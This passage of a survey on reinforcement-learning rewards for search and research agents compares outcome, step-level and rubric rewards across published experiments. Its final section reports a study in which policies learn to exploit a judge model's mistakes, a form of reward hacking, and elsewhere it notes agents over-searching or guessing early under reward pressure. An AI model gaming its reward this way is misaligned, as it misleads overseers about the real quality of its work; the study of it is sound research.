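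Length can distort the gain. A transcript with no documents is shorter than the real one, so comparing the two would mix the effect of length with the effect of evidence. Random documents avoid this because they are about as long as the real ones. Training with random documents as the comparison gave 43.0% accuracy over seven question sets. Training with a transcript with no documents gave 40.3%, no better than omitting the signal. Long answers also have lower total probabilities than short ones, so Liang and colleagues average over the answer's tokens.

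The query's length matters as well, because IG-Search adds the gain only to the advantages of the tokens in the query:

$$\tilde A_{i,p}=\hat A_i+\alpha\,\frac{\widetilde{\text{IG}}_t}{|Q_t|}$$

Here $\hat A_i$ is the ordinary GRPO advantage of rollout i, p is a token in the query of search t, $|Q_t|$ is the number of tokens in that query, and α is 0.3. The tilde on IG means the gain has been adjusted. Without the division by $|Q_t|$, each extra token added another full bonus, so the agent learned to write abnormally long queries and accuracy fell to 40.8%.

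Dividing the gain by the number of tokens in the query makes the correction small. If the first Wundt query had six tokens, each would gain 0.3 × 1.52/6, or about 0.08. In a group of five rollouts with one success, a failed rollout has an advantage of −0.5, so training would still discourage its good query. The gain is decisive only when the outcome gives no signal, as when every rollout fails. Liang and colleagues report that this happened on about 58% of the questions at the start of training and on 10% by the end.

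Liang and colleagues adjust the gains because some are misleading. When the agent searched for the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the page gave the correct year, 1889, but also mentioned 1887. The correct answer was less probable with this page than with random documents, for a gain of −0.24. The adjustments set gains between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, multiply the remaining negative ones by 0.1, and compress very large ones. When negative gains were kept at full strength, the agent learned to avoid searching, and accuracy fell to 39.1%, lower than with no gain signal.

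The baseline for these experiments is AutoRefine, an earlier method that rewards a rollout if its notes contain the correct answer. Averaged over three training runs with each method, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 43.0% with IG-Search and 40.5% with AutoRefine. Across four model sizes, the gain ranged from 2.1 to 3.5 points. This is good evidence that, at least in this set-up, the IG-Search signal helps beyond checking the notes for the answer.

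#### Useful searches and wasted evidence

A search can be useful without finding anything. If the agent checks whether anyone else is known as the father of experimental psychology and finds no rival, it has better grounds for its answer. But the probability of "Maximilian Wundt" may hardly change, in which case the search earns nothing. A well-written query also earns nothing if the collection doesn't contain the page. Every signal that depends on the retrieved text scores these searches the same as badly written ones.

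Another example from Liang and colleagues shows the opposite problem. An agent must name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. Its first search returns a page stating that Robert Zemeckis directed *Forrest Gump*, but the agent notes only the film's title, searches again, and names the producer. The first query earns a gain of 1.58, which doesn't train the agent to read the page properly. Sun and colleagues' intermediate answers would show that the agent couldn't use the page, though their reward would credit neither the query nor the search itself.

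Zhong and colleagues use a similar gain to influence which rollouts the policy learns from, but not to reward them. If a search raises the probability of the correct answer enough, they copy the rollout at that point and continue it in a new branch. They add a hint telling the agent to answer if the evidence is sufficient and otherwise to consider other aspects of the question. After a search with a low score, they prompt the agent to work out what is missing.

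### Rewarding reference sub-questions

StepSearch requires more preparation. Liang and colleagues use GPT-4o to break each training question into sub-questions with search keywords, and they reward each search for how well its results cover the reference documents. For the Wundt question, the sub-questions would be who founded experimental psychology and who the founder's father was. An agent would earn credit for finding a page that names Wilhelm Wundt as the founder, even if the page doesn't mention his parents.

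As with other reference solutions, an agent can lose credit for taking a different valid route. If a single page answers both sub-questions, an agent that stops there may earn less than one that also retrieves the second reference document.

The published results don't show a clear benefit from the extra information. Liang and colleagues report higher accuracy than StepSearch on three of four multi-hop question sets and about the same on the fourth, but the two methods used different training questions and algorithms. In Sun and colleagues' tests, StepSearch scored about two points higher than Search-R1 with the 3-billion-parameter model but lower with the 7-billion-parameter one.

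### Do step rewards win on equal terms?

Most of these comparisons mix the reward with other differences, such as the document collection, the training questions or the model's output format. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, tried to remove those differences. They ran four methods in the same code, with the same 9,000 multi-hop training questions and at most four searches per question:

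- Search-R1 uses only the outcome reward.
- GiGPO also compares matching actions across rollouts.
- Tree-GRPO starts new rollouts from the middle of existing ones and compares the branches.
- IGPO adds the rise in the correct answer's log-probability at each turn.

Only IGPO uses a partial-progress reward. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO divide credit for the final result more finely among turns, but don't measure whether an individual search made progress.

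#### Missing documents

Before comparing the rewards, Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most of this research uses lacks 295,331 documents that the question sets list as supporting evidence. For 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, the agent couldn't retrieve the listed evidence whatever it searched for.

These questions still affected training. With Search-R1, at least one rollout was correct on 1,697 of them, apparently from the model's memory. On 831 of those, every rollout was correct, so the advantages were zero. On the other 866, training may have reinforced whatever searches happened to accompany a lucky guess.

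Adding the missing documents to the training collection improved accuracy by 2 to 6 points on the same test, depending on the method. The gap between the best and worst of the four trained models was at most 1.5 points with the old collection and 4.9 points with the completed one. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of collection changed the results by at most about one point.

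This matters for the other results too, because Liang et al. and Sun et al. also trained on a 2018 version of Wikipedia, partly with HotpotQA, one of the affected question sets. When a document is missing, a gain-based reward gives no credit to a good query for it.

#### Results with the completed collection

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with three models and two ways of writing a search request. One is the structured format that the instruction-trained models already know, and the other is a simpler format with tags. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, averaged over five question sets:

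| Model and request format | Search-R1 (outcome only) | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, structured | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, structured | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

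The outcome reward did best in three of the five settings. Search-R1 and GiGPO both averaged 44.4% across the five, Tree-GRPO 42.6% and IGPO 38.7%. IGPO beat the outcome reward in one setting, by half a point, and lost by more than 11 points in two others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the weaker base model's probabilities are too noisy to show whether a search helped.

The rankings depend on other settings. In the fourth row of the table, Tree-GRPO came first and the outcome reward third. Doubling the training batch from 32 questions to 64 raised the outcome reward's result from 39.6% to 44.9% and put it first. The learning rate also varied by method, to keep training from collapsing, and each result appears to come from a single training run, so differences of one or two points mean little.

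IGPO beat the outcome reward when Zhao and colleagues trained and tested Qwen3-8B with higher search limits, by 0.9 points with a limit of 8 searches, 4.3 with 16 and 1.6 with 32. All of these models did worse than the ones limited to four searches. IGPO also led by one to two points when the training set contained only answerable questions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that step rewards are useless, but it also doesn't reproduce the large advantages reported in some earlier papers. Zhao and colleagues didn't test IG-Search or AutoSearch, so the gains reported for those methods haven't yet been checked in the same way.

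#### What the agents learned about searching

To see whether training improved the searches themselves, Zhao and colleagues ran the trained Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 questions with known supporting documents. At each step, they also asked the untrained model to write the next query from the same transcript. Recall is the share of supporting documents that the queries found, and overlap is the share of results that the agent had already seen:

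| Method | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.00 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

IGPO rewards each search for the information it adds, but its trained agent wrote no better queries than the untrained model. It searched more often and retrieved many documents twice. The untrained model's queries overlapped almost as much at the same points, so the repetition comes mostly from continuing to search after finding the useful evidence. Even so, the IGPO agent had the highest accuracy on these questions, at 66.1% compared with 64.0% for Search-R1.

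Zhao and colleagues conclude that IGPO encourages over-searching because the gain decides the direction of training when the outcome is poor. This explanation seems incomplete. IGPO subtracts the group's average gain, so an extra search earns a positive score only if its gain is above that average. Over-searching also occurred only in some runs. The agent they analysed averaged three searches however many the test allowed, but agents trained with the same method and larger batches averaged about 1.5.

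### Deriving a report rubric from evidence

These signals all need a short correct answer. For a long report, a developer can ask a model to read the question and write a checklist, but the question may not reveal what a good report should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, start from the evidence and write the question last:

1. They sample a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and turn it into a broad question.
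2. A language model reads the retrieved documents and splits the question into narrower ones. It keeps a narrower question only if it can find documents that support an answer.
3. It repeats this to a maximum depth of three. The resulting evidence tree has about 55 questions on average.
4. Working upwards from the narrowest questions, the model writes one research question for the agent and a rubric of about seven weighted items.
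5. A second model checks that the documents support the items and that the research question actually asks for them.

A tree about heat pumps might include the question of how much their output falls in severe cold. The research question could then be whether heat pumps suit northern countries, and one rubric item would require the report to state how much output falls. About 58% of the items are factual like this one. The others are logical, and require a comparison or conclusion that isn't tied to a particular document.

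The second model, GPT-5.1, revised 91.5% of the drafts, dropped 7.9% and left 0.6% unchanged. This left 9,064 training examples.

#### Scoring coverage and citations

A judge model scores the report on each item from 0 to 4, and the rubric reward is the weighted average, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The complete reward adds other qualities:

$$R=0.5\,R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2\,R_{\text{format}}+0.2\,R_{\text{cite}}+0.1\,R_{\text{search}}$$

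The citation reward depends on how well the cited sources support each claim, and the search reward encourages the agent to use the search tools enough. A well-formatted report with good citations and enough searches earns 0.5 even if it covers none of the rubric, while one that covers the whole rubric but cites nothing can earn 0.8. The rubric has the most influence once all the agent's reports are similar in format and citation quality, because GRPO scores each report relative to the others, which cancels any reward they have in common.

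#### Training results

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, first by imitation on 200 examples and then with GRPO on the other 8,864. They tested it on three benchmarks of long research answers, and compared it with DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter model that Shao and colleagues released in 2025. DR Tulu also trains on report rubrics, but it starts from existing questions and revises the rubrics during training, using the policy's own rollouts and searches. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks, out of 100:

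| Model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Rollouts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 60.8 | 68.3 | 71,680 | 750 |
| DR Tulu | 59.9 | 68.2 | 486,400 | 9,700 |

Both models improved by about eight points with reinforcement learning, and training with the new rubrics took about a seventh of the rollouts to reach the same level. GPU-hours also depend on the hardware and the speed of the search tools, so the number of rollouts is the fairer comparison. On the benchmark that scores citations, Zhu and colleagues' model improved from 83.9 to 91.5 on citation precision (whether the cited sources support the claims) and from 61.4 to 72.2 on citation recall (whether claims have supporting citations). Since the reward includes a separate term for citations, these gains can't all come from the rubric.

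To test the rubric on its own, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions and the other rewards and changed only how they wrote the items. After 75 training steps, the average scores were:

| Source of the rubric | Average score |
|---|---|
| Evidence tree, revised by GPT-5.1 | 67.1 |
| Evidence tree, revised by an open model | 67.0 |
| Evidence tree, not revised | 65.6 |
| Question alone | 64.8 |
| Question and documents found by searching for it | 63.3 |

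The complete method beat both ways of writing a rubric from the question. The unrevised tree led the question-only rubric by 0.8 points and revision added another 1.5, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that most of the signal comes from the tree. More training on the same examples didn't help and could lower the scores. Doubling both the examples and the steps brought the average to 69.4.

They also tested how well the rubrics detect false statements by replacing three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors in each of 750 reports. The evidence-tree rubric scored the original above the altered version in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for a rubric written from the question and search results. A rubric item tied to a specific document can catch a wrong date that a general accuracy item might miss.

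#### Coverage without judgement

This test measures whether a rubric rewards correct facts, but not whether it rewards good judgement, such as deciding which facts matter or what to conclude when they conflict. If the items had equal weights, a report that listed all the required facts and drew no conclusions could earn about 58% of the rubric reward. A rubric derived from documents may also favour questions that documents answer directly, because the method drops any sub-question it can't find support for.

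The benchmark results fit this concern, though other explanations are possible. On DeepResearch Bench, which scores several qualities of a report separately, reinforcement learning raised the depth score of Zhu and colleagues' model from 36.0 to 41.8. GPT-5 with search scored 51.5. Zhu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to stronger base models and better search tools.

In an example they chose, the task was to analyze several firms' investments, products and strategies. DR Tulu's report covered the firms one by one. Their own model's report began with a general pattern and ended by comparing the firms' roles, such as platform builder and large-scale adopter. The logical items may have encouraged this structure, but a judge can more easily confirm that a report contains a comparison than that the comparison is right.

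## On which tasks does partial credit speed up learning?

Results on partial credit are mixed. Rewarding coding models for their pass rates didn't improve them, but BEACON's largest reported gain came on its longest tasks, and Tev's smaller model raised its average score only when the reward included progress. Differences in task length and model strength could explain much of this variation. A few experiments vary one of the two and keep the rest of the training fixed.

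### Why longer tasks take more rollouts

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* gives a theoretical reason to expect partial credit to matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has n steps, and the agent completes each step with probability p once that step's prerequisites are done. Each rollout gives a noisy estimate of how the policy should change, and the estimate's signal-to-noise ratio is its mean divided by its standard deviation. Averaging N rollouts multiplies this ratio by √N, so the number of rollouts needed for a clear update grows as one over the square of the single-rollout ratio.

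| Reward | Ratio for one rollout | Rollouts needed grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | $p^{n/2}$ | $(1/p)^n$ |
| Share of steps completed, given to every turn | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $n$ |
| Credit for each step at its own turn, steps independent | $\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ |
| Credit for each step at its own turn, each step needs all earlier ones | constant | constant |

With p = 0.5, the first row gives 4,096 for a 12-step task and about 16.8 million for a 24-step task. In the paper's simulated task, an agent rewarded only for the outcome needs more than 12 million samples to succeed once.

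The last two rows come from the same formula. If C is the number of steps a rollout completes, the ratio is proportional to the mean of C divided by its standard deviation. For n independent steps at p = 0.5, the mean is n/2 and the standard deviation is √n/2, so the quotient is √n. A longer task therefore gives a clearer update, because each rollout contains more separate attempts to learn from. In a long chain where each step depends on the one before, a rollout completes about one step on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the quotient stays near 0.71 however long the chain is.

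The theorem depends on strong assumptions: every step has the same chance of success, steps succeed or fail independently once their prerequisites are met, the agent attempts step t at turn t, and an action affects only whether its own step succeeds. The last assumption excludes the case where immediate credit misleads because the agent must delete a finished table of totals to repair the workbook's formula. The theorem also covers only how noisy the update is. An update with little noise can still favor the wrong algorithm, as when a brute-force program gets credit for passing 84% of the tests.

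Turn-by-turn credit loses its advantage when many steps depend on a rare early success. If an agent rarely logs in, but logging in unlocks dozens of easy steps, a few lucky rollouts earn most of the credit. In the worst case, the ratio falls to 1/√n, the same as when the whole rollout shares one score.

### Word problems with 8, 16 and 24 operations

For each problem, a language model turns one reference solution into a list of yes/no points and records which points make others redundant. In one problem, the model being trained must find the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest from a long list of mostly irrelevant facts. The points are that Pine Ridge has 4 eagles, that Beverly Forest has 4 more than that, that the total is therefore 8, and that the reply gives 8 as its final answer. A judge model reads the reply up to the end of each segment and counts the points reached. The segment's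 reward is the increase in that count.

Reaching a later point also counts as reaching the points it makes redundant, so a reply that finds the answer by another route gets full credit. The paper proves that if some policy can succeed every time, the best policies are the same under this reward as under the outcome reward. If no policy can do so, this reward can favour caution, as can any reward based on the fraction of steps completed.

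The clearest test used GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems. The researchers built separate sets of problems that need 8, 16 or 24 operations, and trained Qwen3-1.7B on each set with the same number of tokens. Replies had no natural turns, so they divided them into four segments of equal length. The table gives the share of problems solved:

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
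|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Probability the model gives the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points reached, one score for the whole reply | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, scored by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

On the shortest problems, the outcome reward worked well and scoring by segment did slightly worse. At 16 operations, the outcome reward barely improved the model, while both forms of partial credit raised success to several times its starting level. At 24 operations, only scoring by segment made much difference. The reference solution alone doesn't account for the gain, because the fourth row's method also uses it and failed on the longer problems. Rewarding segments for being logically correct did worse than the outcome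 reward at every length; a segment can be correct without bringing the model closer to the answer.

Two details of the recipe mattered as much as the partial credit itself. The researchers added the outcome reward to every segment's reward, and they subtracted the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation. On problems with 24 operations, leaving out the outcome reward lowered success from 19.1% to 6.3%, and dividing by the standard deviation lowered it to 7.1%. Both rates were close to the model's success rate before training. A developer who tried partial credit on these problems with standard GRPO normalisation, which divides by the standard deviation, would have concluded that it didn't work.

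The researchers also trained models on two multi-turn games, in which a program could check every step. In one, the model solves a series of unrelated arithmetic puzzles. In the other, it applies a series of operations to a grid of numbers, and one mistake spoils everything after it. Turn-by-turn credit beat the outcome reward in both games, and its lead grew as the games got longer. It grew faster with the unrelated puzzles, as the theorem predicts.

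### Problems the model almost never solves

Competition mathematics problems can be compared by difficulty instead of length. The harder set had 382 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all sixteen attempts but could solve at least sometimes after reading the first ten paragraphs of a solution. About 95% of rollouts were usable for training when the reward was based on points reached, compared with about 0.2% with the outcome reward.

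The untrained model solved 0.4% of these problems in a single attempt, and training on the outcome reward left that rate unchanged. Training with a reward for points reached raised it to 3.5%, and raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts from 2.3% to 14.8%. The best competing method, which shows the model the start of a solution in half of its training prompts, reached 1.2% in a single attempt and 6.3% in eight.

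On an easier set, the model solved 15.6% of the training problems before training. It solved 45.9% of new problems after training on points reached and 44.1% after training on the outcome. Compared with the model trained on the outcome, the model trained on points reached scored 2.5 points higher on one recent mathematics competition and 2.5 points lower on another. As in the pass-rate experiments, partial credit added little where the model could already learn from its own successes.

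### Four rewards for planning a trip

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, restaurants, attractions and places to stay, then writes an itinerary. A program checks the plan against eight commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the user's constraints, such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

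They first trained each model to imitate 1,198 successful rollouts, which had an average of nine tool calls. Then they used GRPO, with groups of eight rollouts, 1,000 training requests and one of four rewards:

- The dense sum adds up all the scores, including the share of common-sense rules met, the share of user constraints met, and a point for meeting every rule of either kind.
- The semi-sparse reward gives one point for meeting all the common-sense rules, one for meeting all the user's constraints, and one for full success.
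- The binary reward gives one point for full success.
- The staged reward uses the dense sum for two passes through the training requests, the semi-sparse reward for the next two, and the binary reward for the last.

A plan that repeats one restaurant but is otherwise perfect meets 7 of 8 common-sense rules and all the user's constraints. It earns 0.875 + 1 + 1 = 2.875 from the dense sum, 1 from the semi-sparse reward and 0 from the binary reward.

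Wu and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 new requests. They also tested them on seven sets of factual questions with a Wikipedia search tool, a task that the reinforcement learning never covered. The table gives the average score on those sets after the success rate on travel requests:

| Reward | 1.5 billion: travel / questions | 3 billion: travel / questions | 7 billion: travel / questions |
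|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9% / 11.5% | 12.2% / 30.7% | 19.7% / 41.9% |
| Dense sum | 33.1% / 24.3% | 47.0% / 31.6% | 62.8% / 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% / 25.6% | 48.2% / 34.2% | 58.9% / 42.9% |
| Binary | 33.8% / 21.8% | 46.6% / 31.6% | 60.9% / 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% / 16.9% | 49.9% / 35.0% | 57.0% / 41.1% |

The staged reward produced the highest travel success at the two smaller model sizes, and the dense sum did at the largest. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance and that stronger ones can learn directly from a dense reward. They also conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient, because the binary reward never ranked first.

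### Are the gaps larger than chance?

The binary reward trailed the best alternative by 1.1 points at the smallest size, 3.3 at the middle size and 1.9 at the largest. With 1,000 test requests, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of about 2.2 points from test sampling alone, if the two sets of results are independent. All three gaps are less than twice that. If the four rewards were equally good, there would still be a 42% chance that the binary one didn't come first at any size.

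Scores also vary between training runs, and the table has only one result for each combination. Wu and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by its score on 180 other requests, and the standard error of a single score on those can be nearly four points. Judging by Sahu and Pandey's repeated trainings, another run could easily reverse a gap of a few points. The largest gap at any size, 5.8 points between the dense sum and the staged reward at 7 billion parameters, is harder to attribute to the test sample but might still come from the training run.

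The training method and the difficulty of the training requests changed the results much more than the reward did. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the semi-sparse reward, replacing GRPO with a method that discards groups whose rewards are all equal raised success from 30.1% to 36.9%. A method that starts extra branches where the model is uncertain reached 37.5%. Both results are higher than GRPO achieved with any of the four rewards at that size. With the 3-billion-parameter model and the staged reward, success was 25.9% after training only on hard requests and 49.9% after training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard ones.

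That last comparison weakens the case for partial credit. The staged reward uses the dense sum for the first two fifths of training, so the model got partial credit on the hard requests and still did badly. No matching run used the binary reward, so the early credit may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't substitute for easier requests.

Scores on factual questions don't follow the density of the reward either. At 7 billion parameters, the dense sum lowered the average from 41.9% to 36.7%, the worst result of the four rewards. Wu and colleagues argue that overly dense rewards make the model overfit to travel planning, which they call an alignment tax. But the binary reward, the least dense, also lowered the average, to 38.7%, while the semi-sparse reward raised it slightly. The staged reward was the worst of the four for the smallest model and the best for the middle-sized one. The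 dense sum did lower scores on all seven question sets, so it probably reduced general search ability somewhat, although one set, Bamboogle, accounts for 44% of the drop.

### Training web agents without partial credit

OpenWebRL, a browser agent from Yang and colleagues, shows that an agent can learn well from a reward for the whole rollout. A rollout receives a positive reward only if the agent used the required format and a judge model rated the task complete. Repeated format errors receive a negative reward, and everything else receives 0. The 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way completed 67.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web and 64.0% in DeepShop, two benchmarks on live websites. It outperformed earlier open agents, including some with twice as many parameters.

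Several parts of the design make successes common enough, or rollouts short enough, for such a reward to work:

- Before reinforcement learning, the agent imitated 412 successful rollouts by a much larger model on 70 websites. Yang and colleagues kept the shortest success for each task.
- The agent can issue several commands in one turn, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter, which reduces the number of turns.
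- After every command, the browser environment returns a short message about what changed on the page, for example that a scroll failed or that the typed text doesn't match.

The last of these gives the agent some of the information in a turn-by-turn reward, but as text it can read while it acts. If the agent sees that what it typed didn't appear, it can type it again in the same rollout instead of waiting for training to discourage the mistake.

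The scores show that a strong web agent can be trained without partial credit, but not whether partial credit would have improved this agent or trained it to the same level with fewer rollouts. Imitation also accounts for an unknown part of the result.

Cost is another reason to judge only whole rollouts on live websites. One training run needs about 43,200 calls to the judge, which cost roughly $545 with GPT-4.1. If rollouts took ten turns, judging every turn at the same price per call would cost about $5,450. Yang and colleagues avoided most of the cost of GPT-4.1 by training an 8-billion-parameter judge to replace it.

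### Dividing a long task into short ones

Some long tasks divide into parts that a developer can score separately. In *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model keeps notes on a user's conversations so that another model can later answer questions from them. The conversations can run to dozens of sessions, so it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which notes helped.

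Shen and colleagues therefore have a stronger model write questions and answers about each session before training begins. At each session, the policy writes several alternative sets of notes, and each set earns

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{valid}]\cdot r_{\text{task}}\cdot(1-\lambda\,\ell)$$

$r_{\text{task}}$ is the share of that session's questions that a capable model answers correctly from the notes, ℓ is a penalty between 0 and 1 for storing the wrong amount of text, and λ is its weight. Badly formatted notes earn 0. If the model answers four of a session's five questions correctly, ℓ is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the reward is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.72.

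The 50 conversations Shen and colleagues used for imitation had about 48 sessions each. At that length, a reward for each session gives about 48 comparisons between alternatives, while a final reward gives one. The policy also learns from its notes in the session where it wrote them, so credit doesn't have to pass back through later sessions. However, the questions used to reward a session cover only that session and its links to earlier notes, so they may miss a detail that matters only because of something said twenty sessions later.

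The trained model hadn't trained on LoCoMo, a benchmark with up to 35 sessions per conversation, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 84.2% of its questions correctly using the model's notes, a better result than with Claude's own notes. The score doesn't show how much the denser rewards helped, though, because the model first learned from Claude's notes, and the training gave extra weight to whichever type of note the answering model retrieved most.

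The same difficulty affects the main results for robots and household simulations. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model using PPO with two extra reward signals, one for reaching sub-goals and one for shaping the agent's behaviour. The model scored 65.2% on household planning tasks and 48.3% on control of a robot arm, ahead of GPT-4o on both. But *ERA* also gave the model several kinds of preparatory training, had it summarise its own history, and calculated advantages for whole turns, so the final scores combine the effects of all these changes.

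### The conditions that successful cases share

Partial credit helped most where the model rarely succeeded on any of its training tasks. A low average success rate isn't enough to identify those cases. The small travel agent began reinforcement learning at a 6.9% success rate, and the word-problem model began at 5.6% on problems with 16 operations. The outcome reward raised the travel agent to 33.8% but the word-problem model only to 8.4%. One likely reason is that the word problems were all equally long, whereas 40% of the travel requests were easy and could supply early successes. Before adding partial credit, a developer can check how many groups contain at least one success and, if few do, try a wider range of difficulty.

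The outcome also has to stay in the reward while the model learns to finish. Without it, the word-problem model learned almost nothing at 24 operations, and BEACON's agent got much worse when Wang, Yan and colleagues removed it. The exception was the set of 382 hard mathematics problems, where the researchers rewarded only the points reached. At the shorter of two reply lengths, no attempt could succeed at first, so there was hardly any outcome to learn from. When they allowed replies twice as long, the policy began to guess an answer early and stop. They suspect pressure to finish within the limit caused this.

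Finally, the progress score has to rise with the chance of success, and the work on progressive point matching tests this before training. The policy gets the first 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a reference solution and continues several times from each point. A good score should rise with the share of continuations that succeed. The judge's instructions were chosen using this test, and the final version had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the success rate, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary rubric prompt. The test needs a reference solution and a policy that can finish the task from at least one of these points. For an agent, it also needs an environment that can start from a partly finished state.

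## How does partial credit distort what an agent learns?

A progress score that predicts success before training can stop predicting it later, because training changes the rollouts it ranks. The score may then keep rising while the success rate falls. If a judge assigns the credit, the policy can also learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly approves. And a policy can collect credit for easy items without getting better at the hard ones.

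### The score rises while success falls

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested partial credit on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score each turn between −1 and 1, so that the scores in a rollout add up to its final reward. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on the sum of these scores, with no outcome reward. The success rate rose at first and then declined, while the average score climbed throughout, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have missed the decline.

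The likely cause is that the scoring model predicts the final reward well only for rollouts like those it was trained on. As the policy changes, it produces different rollouts, and training favours the ones that the scoring model overrates.

Liu and colleagues still found a use for the scores. Their method, reward-swap policy optimization (RSPO), uses them to find successful rollouts and trains the final model on the outcome reward. It repeats a cycle:

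1. Copy the policy and train the copy for three updates on the turn scores.
2. Let the copy attempt a batch of tasks, and store its rollouts with their outcome rewards in place of the turn scores.
3. Train the original policy for three updates on outcome rewards. Seven eighths of each batch are its own new rollouts, and one eighth comes from the stored ones, starting with those that have the highest outcome rewards.
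4. Discard the copy and the stored rollouts, and start again from the improved policy.

An overrated rollout does little harm here, because failed rollouts have low outcome rewards and are rarely picked. When Liu and colleagues picked stored rollouts at random instead, WebShop success fell to 12.8%, which they attribute to the many early failures among those rollouts.

The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs:

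| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, with RSPO | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion, GiGPO | 88.8% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| 1.5 billion, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion, GiGPO | 92.4% | 95.3% | 75.3% | 77.3% |
| 7 billion, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

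RSPO improved all twelve results, by 6.9 points on average for the smaller model and 3.2 for the larger, though many of the individual gains are no bigger than the spread between training runs. Liu and colleagues kept the size of each update equal, but with their settings RSPO needs 896 rollouts per cycle and GRPO needs 384. The extra rollouts alone don't explain the gain, since a version of RSPO that trained the copy on outcome rewards reached only 64.1% on WebShop, about the same as plain GRPO.

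The number of updates on the turn scores seems to matter. In a separate set of runs, GRPO alone solved 61.7% of WebShop tasks. Adding one update per cycle on the turn scores gave 65.6%, adding three gave 66.4%, and adding five or ten gave 61.7% again. This fits the rise and decline when training on the turn scores alone, but the percentages look like shares of 128 attempts, so the largest gap would be six tasks.

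Liu and colleagues also counted how often the agent visited identical states within a fixed window. Between updates 50 and 145, the count rose from 1,011 to 1,167 with GRPO and fell from 917 to 623 with RSPO. They take this as evidence of broader exploration, but it could also result from success, because an agent that shops well has less reason to return to the same page.

### The policy learns the judge's mistakes

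In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a fallible judge scores answers against a rubric, or checklist. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing better at the intended task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote single replies instead of acting over many turns, but a judge can make the same mistakes when scoring a multi-turn rollout.

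One model judged the replies during training, either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored 300 test replies with the same rubrics every 25 updates, and its verdicts never entered training. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had newly begun to credit since the last check, and calculated what share of them all three panel members rejected, counting each item by its weight:

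| Training judge and field | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | −0.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend | −0.31 |

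In the last column, a judge that didn't see the rubric compares the trained model with the untrained one on a scale from 1 to 7. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, so a more capable policy didn't prevent it.

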